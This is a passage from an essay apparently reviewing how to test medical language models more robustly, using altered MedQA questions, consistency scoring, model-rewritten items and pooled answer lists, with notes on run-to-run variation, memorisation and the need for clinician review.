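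Automatic checks are a poor substitute for clinicians. Purkayastha and colleagues gave six models 150 MedQA questions and asked them to make the smallest realistic change that would make a specified wrong option correct, then answer the altered question. The models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%). MedGemma 27B succeeded 63.3% of the time, and the other five averaged less than 18%. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with signs of Crohn's disease from a man to a woman, which did not change the correct answer.

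Some of these tasks may have been impossible. The target was always the first option other than the model's original answer, even if no realistic change could make it correct. For the heparin question, the target was 3,000 units, but if it had been 30 units, the man would have had to weigh 1 kg. Two of the tested models judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked them.

The same experiment shows how a supposedly "irrelevant" change can contradict the case. The researchers put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of the questions, and 20.3% of answers changed. The program defaulted to age 45 when a question didn't open with a description of the patient, so the phrase could appear before a case about a newborn, and a clinician would have rejected that pair.

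Two doctors could check each question by answering every version without seeing the key. The experimenter would keep a question only if both doctors reached the intended answer on every version. These doctors shouldn't also be in the comparison group, because keeping only the questions they answered correctly guarantees that they do well.

At least half of the questions should be new. If a model's accuracy falls by 20 points on altered MedQA questions but by only 5 points on altered new questions of similar difficulty, memory of the published versions is a likely reason for the larger drop. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark that researchers can regenerate, in which six leading LLMs take part in a round robin. Regenerating the questions helps against memorisation, but the exam on the invented gland suggests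 that LLMs may find cues in questions that other LLMs wrote, so doctors should write at least some of the new ones.

### Repeated runs and the direction of change

The experimenter should run each version several times and measure how often the answer changes between identical runs. If the answers differ 8% of the time between two runs of the original and 20% of the time between the original and an altered version, much of the 20% is ordinary variation.

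Repetition is especially important when researchers look only at questions a model first got right. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) includes such a measure for 2,382 pairs in which NOTA replaced the correct answer. Some of the first answers will have been lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It would score 85%. If it then retook only the questions it had got right, guessing again where it didn't know the answer, it would get about 96% of them right and seem to have lost 4 points although nothing had changed.

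More runs can't make up for a poor choice of questions. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam in five waves. On the unaltered versions, accuracy ranged from 98.7% on the easiest problem to 0.3% on the hardest. Problems this easy or this hard reveal little about differences between models, and accuracy on the hardest can barely fall when they are altered, because models almost never solve the originals.

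The results should include both kinds of split pair, right to wrong and wrong to right, as in the two-by-two table that Jiang and colleagues use, along with the answers themselves. A model that chooses 3,000 units for the 50 kg man and 6,000 for the 100 kg man is wrong both times, so this would appear in the table as no change. But its answer doubled with the weight, as it should have, so the model used the patient's weight and made the same mistake both times.

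### Scoring consistency across altered options

Some recent proposals get more information from existing questions without writing new ones. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, made 26 versions of each five-option MedQA question by reordering the options, removing distractors or adding NOTA. The correct answer was always on the list. They then counted how many questions a model got right in every version:

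| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Right in all versions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% | 0.74 |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 18% | 0.32 |
| BioMedical Llama3 8B | 73% | 31% | 0.42 |
| BioMistral 7B | 38% | 11% | 0.28 |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 were almost equally accurate but differed considerably in consistency. The consistency standard is very strict, however, because a model with an independent 99% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 26 right only 77% of the time.

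The adjusted score, which multiplies ordinary accuracy by one minus the gap between the first two columns, is harder to interpret than the share of questions answered correctly in all versions. The adjustment lowers BioMistral's score less than MedLlama3's, mainly because BioMistral answered fewer questions correctly to begin with.

Getting all 26 versions right practically rules out lucky guessing and a strong preference for one letter. But a model could still pass by remembering "1,500 units" or following wording cues, because the patient never changes and NOTA is never correct.

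### Letting the model rewrite the question

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had models change a question so that a different option became correct, and then answer the new question. In their example, "What is the capital of France?" becomes "What is the capital of England?", with the same four cities as options. In another version of the task, the models had to make all the original options wrong and add NOTA.

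The researchers counted a test only if the model had answered the original multiple-choice question correctly. On medical concepts, models chose the intended new option about 71% of the time and "none of the above" about 58% of the time. These percentages are converted from the paper's scores of 0.61 and 0.47, which are adjusted for guessing. When the researchers repeated 200 tests of various kinds five times each, an average of 92.3% of a test's runs gave its most common result, so chance variation explains only part of the failures.

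A failure could mean that the model rewrote the question badly or that it answered a good question wrongly. A model can also succeed with incorrect medical knowledge. If it wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it can write a question based on that belief and then answer it consistently.

There is some evidence of this problem. Models that agreed with themselves more often across twelve kinds of test also repeated more of the mistakes in a physician-validated set, even after adjusting for their MedQA scores (p = 0.036). The link depends on differences between a small number of models. Within a single model, greater consistency on a medical concept didn't predict more mistakes on it. The result is still a good reason to have clinicians, rather than the model, decide the correct answers.

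### Pooling the answers to several questions

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, combine the options of several related questions into one list and ask the model to match each question to its answer. For five questions with four options each, the list has 20 options, and the model can use each only once. The chance of guessing all five correctly is:

1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 1 in 1.9 million

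With separate lists, it would be 1 in 1,024. The researchers call the resulting fall in accuracy the "elimination credit" because they attribute it to models ruling out a question's own distractors. On questions about long texts, it ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 24 points for the weakest models. Nine models also answered medical questions with images, grouped in threes. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen3.5 27B, fell from 42.9% to 34.9%. All the models ran without extended reasoning or with as little as possible.

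A longer list could be harder just because of its length. To check this, the researchers kept the length the same but replaced the distractors with correct answers to unrelated questions. On the long texts, five models averaged 75.8% with separate options, 59.6% with the ordinary pooled lists and 84.2% with the lists of unrelated answers. The plausible distractors, not the length, therefore caused the fall.

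The researchers also removed some correct answers and allowed the models to write "none". The nine models that answered the medical image questions still gave an answer to 96% to 100% of the questions that no longer had a correct one, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 54%. On the long texts, adding a printed "none" option reduced these mistakes in every model but also made ten of eleven models reject more questions that did have an answer.

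Pooling is a particular problem in medicine because an option from one question may also be a good answer to another. If the question about painful urination shared a list with a question that had gonorrhoea as an option, the man would have two reasonable diagnoses. Three models screened the long-text questions for such overlaps and flagged 7.5% of the questions. A clinician would need to check medical questions. Elimination also isn't necessarily a shortcut, since it can involve reasoning about the patient.

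### What the answers alone can't settle

A model could pass every version of the heparin question because it has learned, as many students do, to multiply the three numbers in questions of this type. To test whether it understands what the numbers mean, an experimenter could add that the man already has 0.2 units of heparin per mL in his blood. He would then need 60 × 50 × 0.3 = 900 units. A model that still answers 1,500 has applied a formula without regard to its purpose, but a model that answers 900 may just have learned a slightly better formula. Each further variation eliminates some simple rules, but no finite set of variations can eliminate all of them.

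A model's behaviour also doesn't show how it reaches its answers. Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so people and LLMs may not both rely on a graded form of pattern matching, although *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* interprets their similar errors as a sign that they do. Even a model that made no mistakes could work quite differently from a doctor. To learn how a model works, researchers have to intervene inside it, as in the experiment that suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia. They could do the same while a model answers the five versions of a question.
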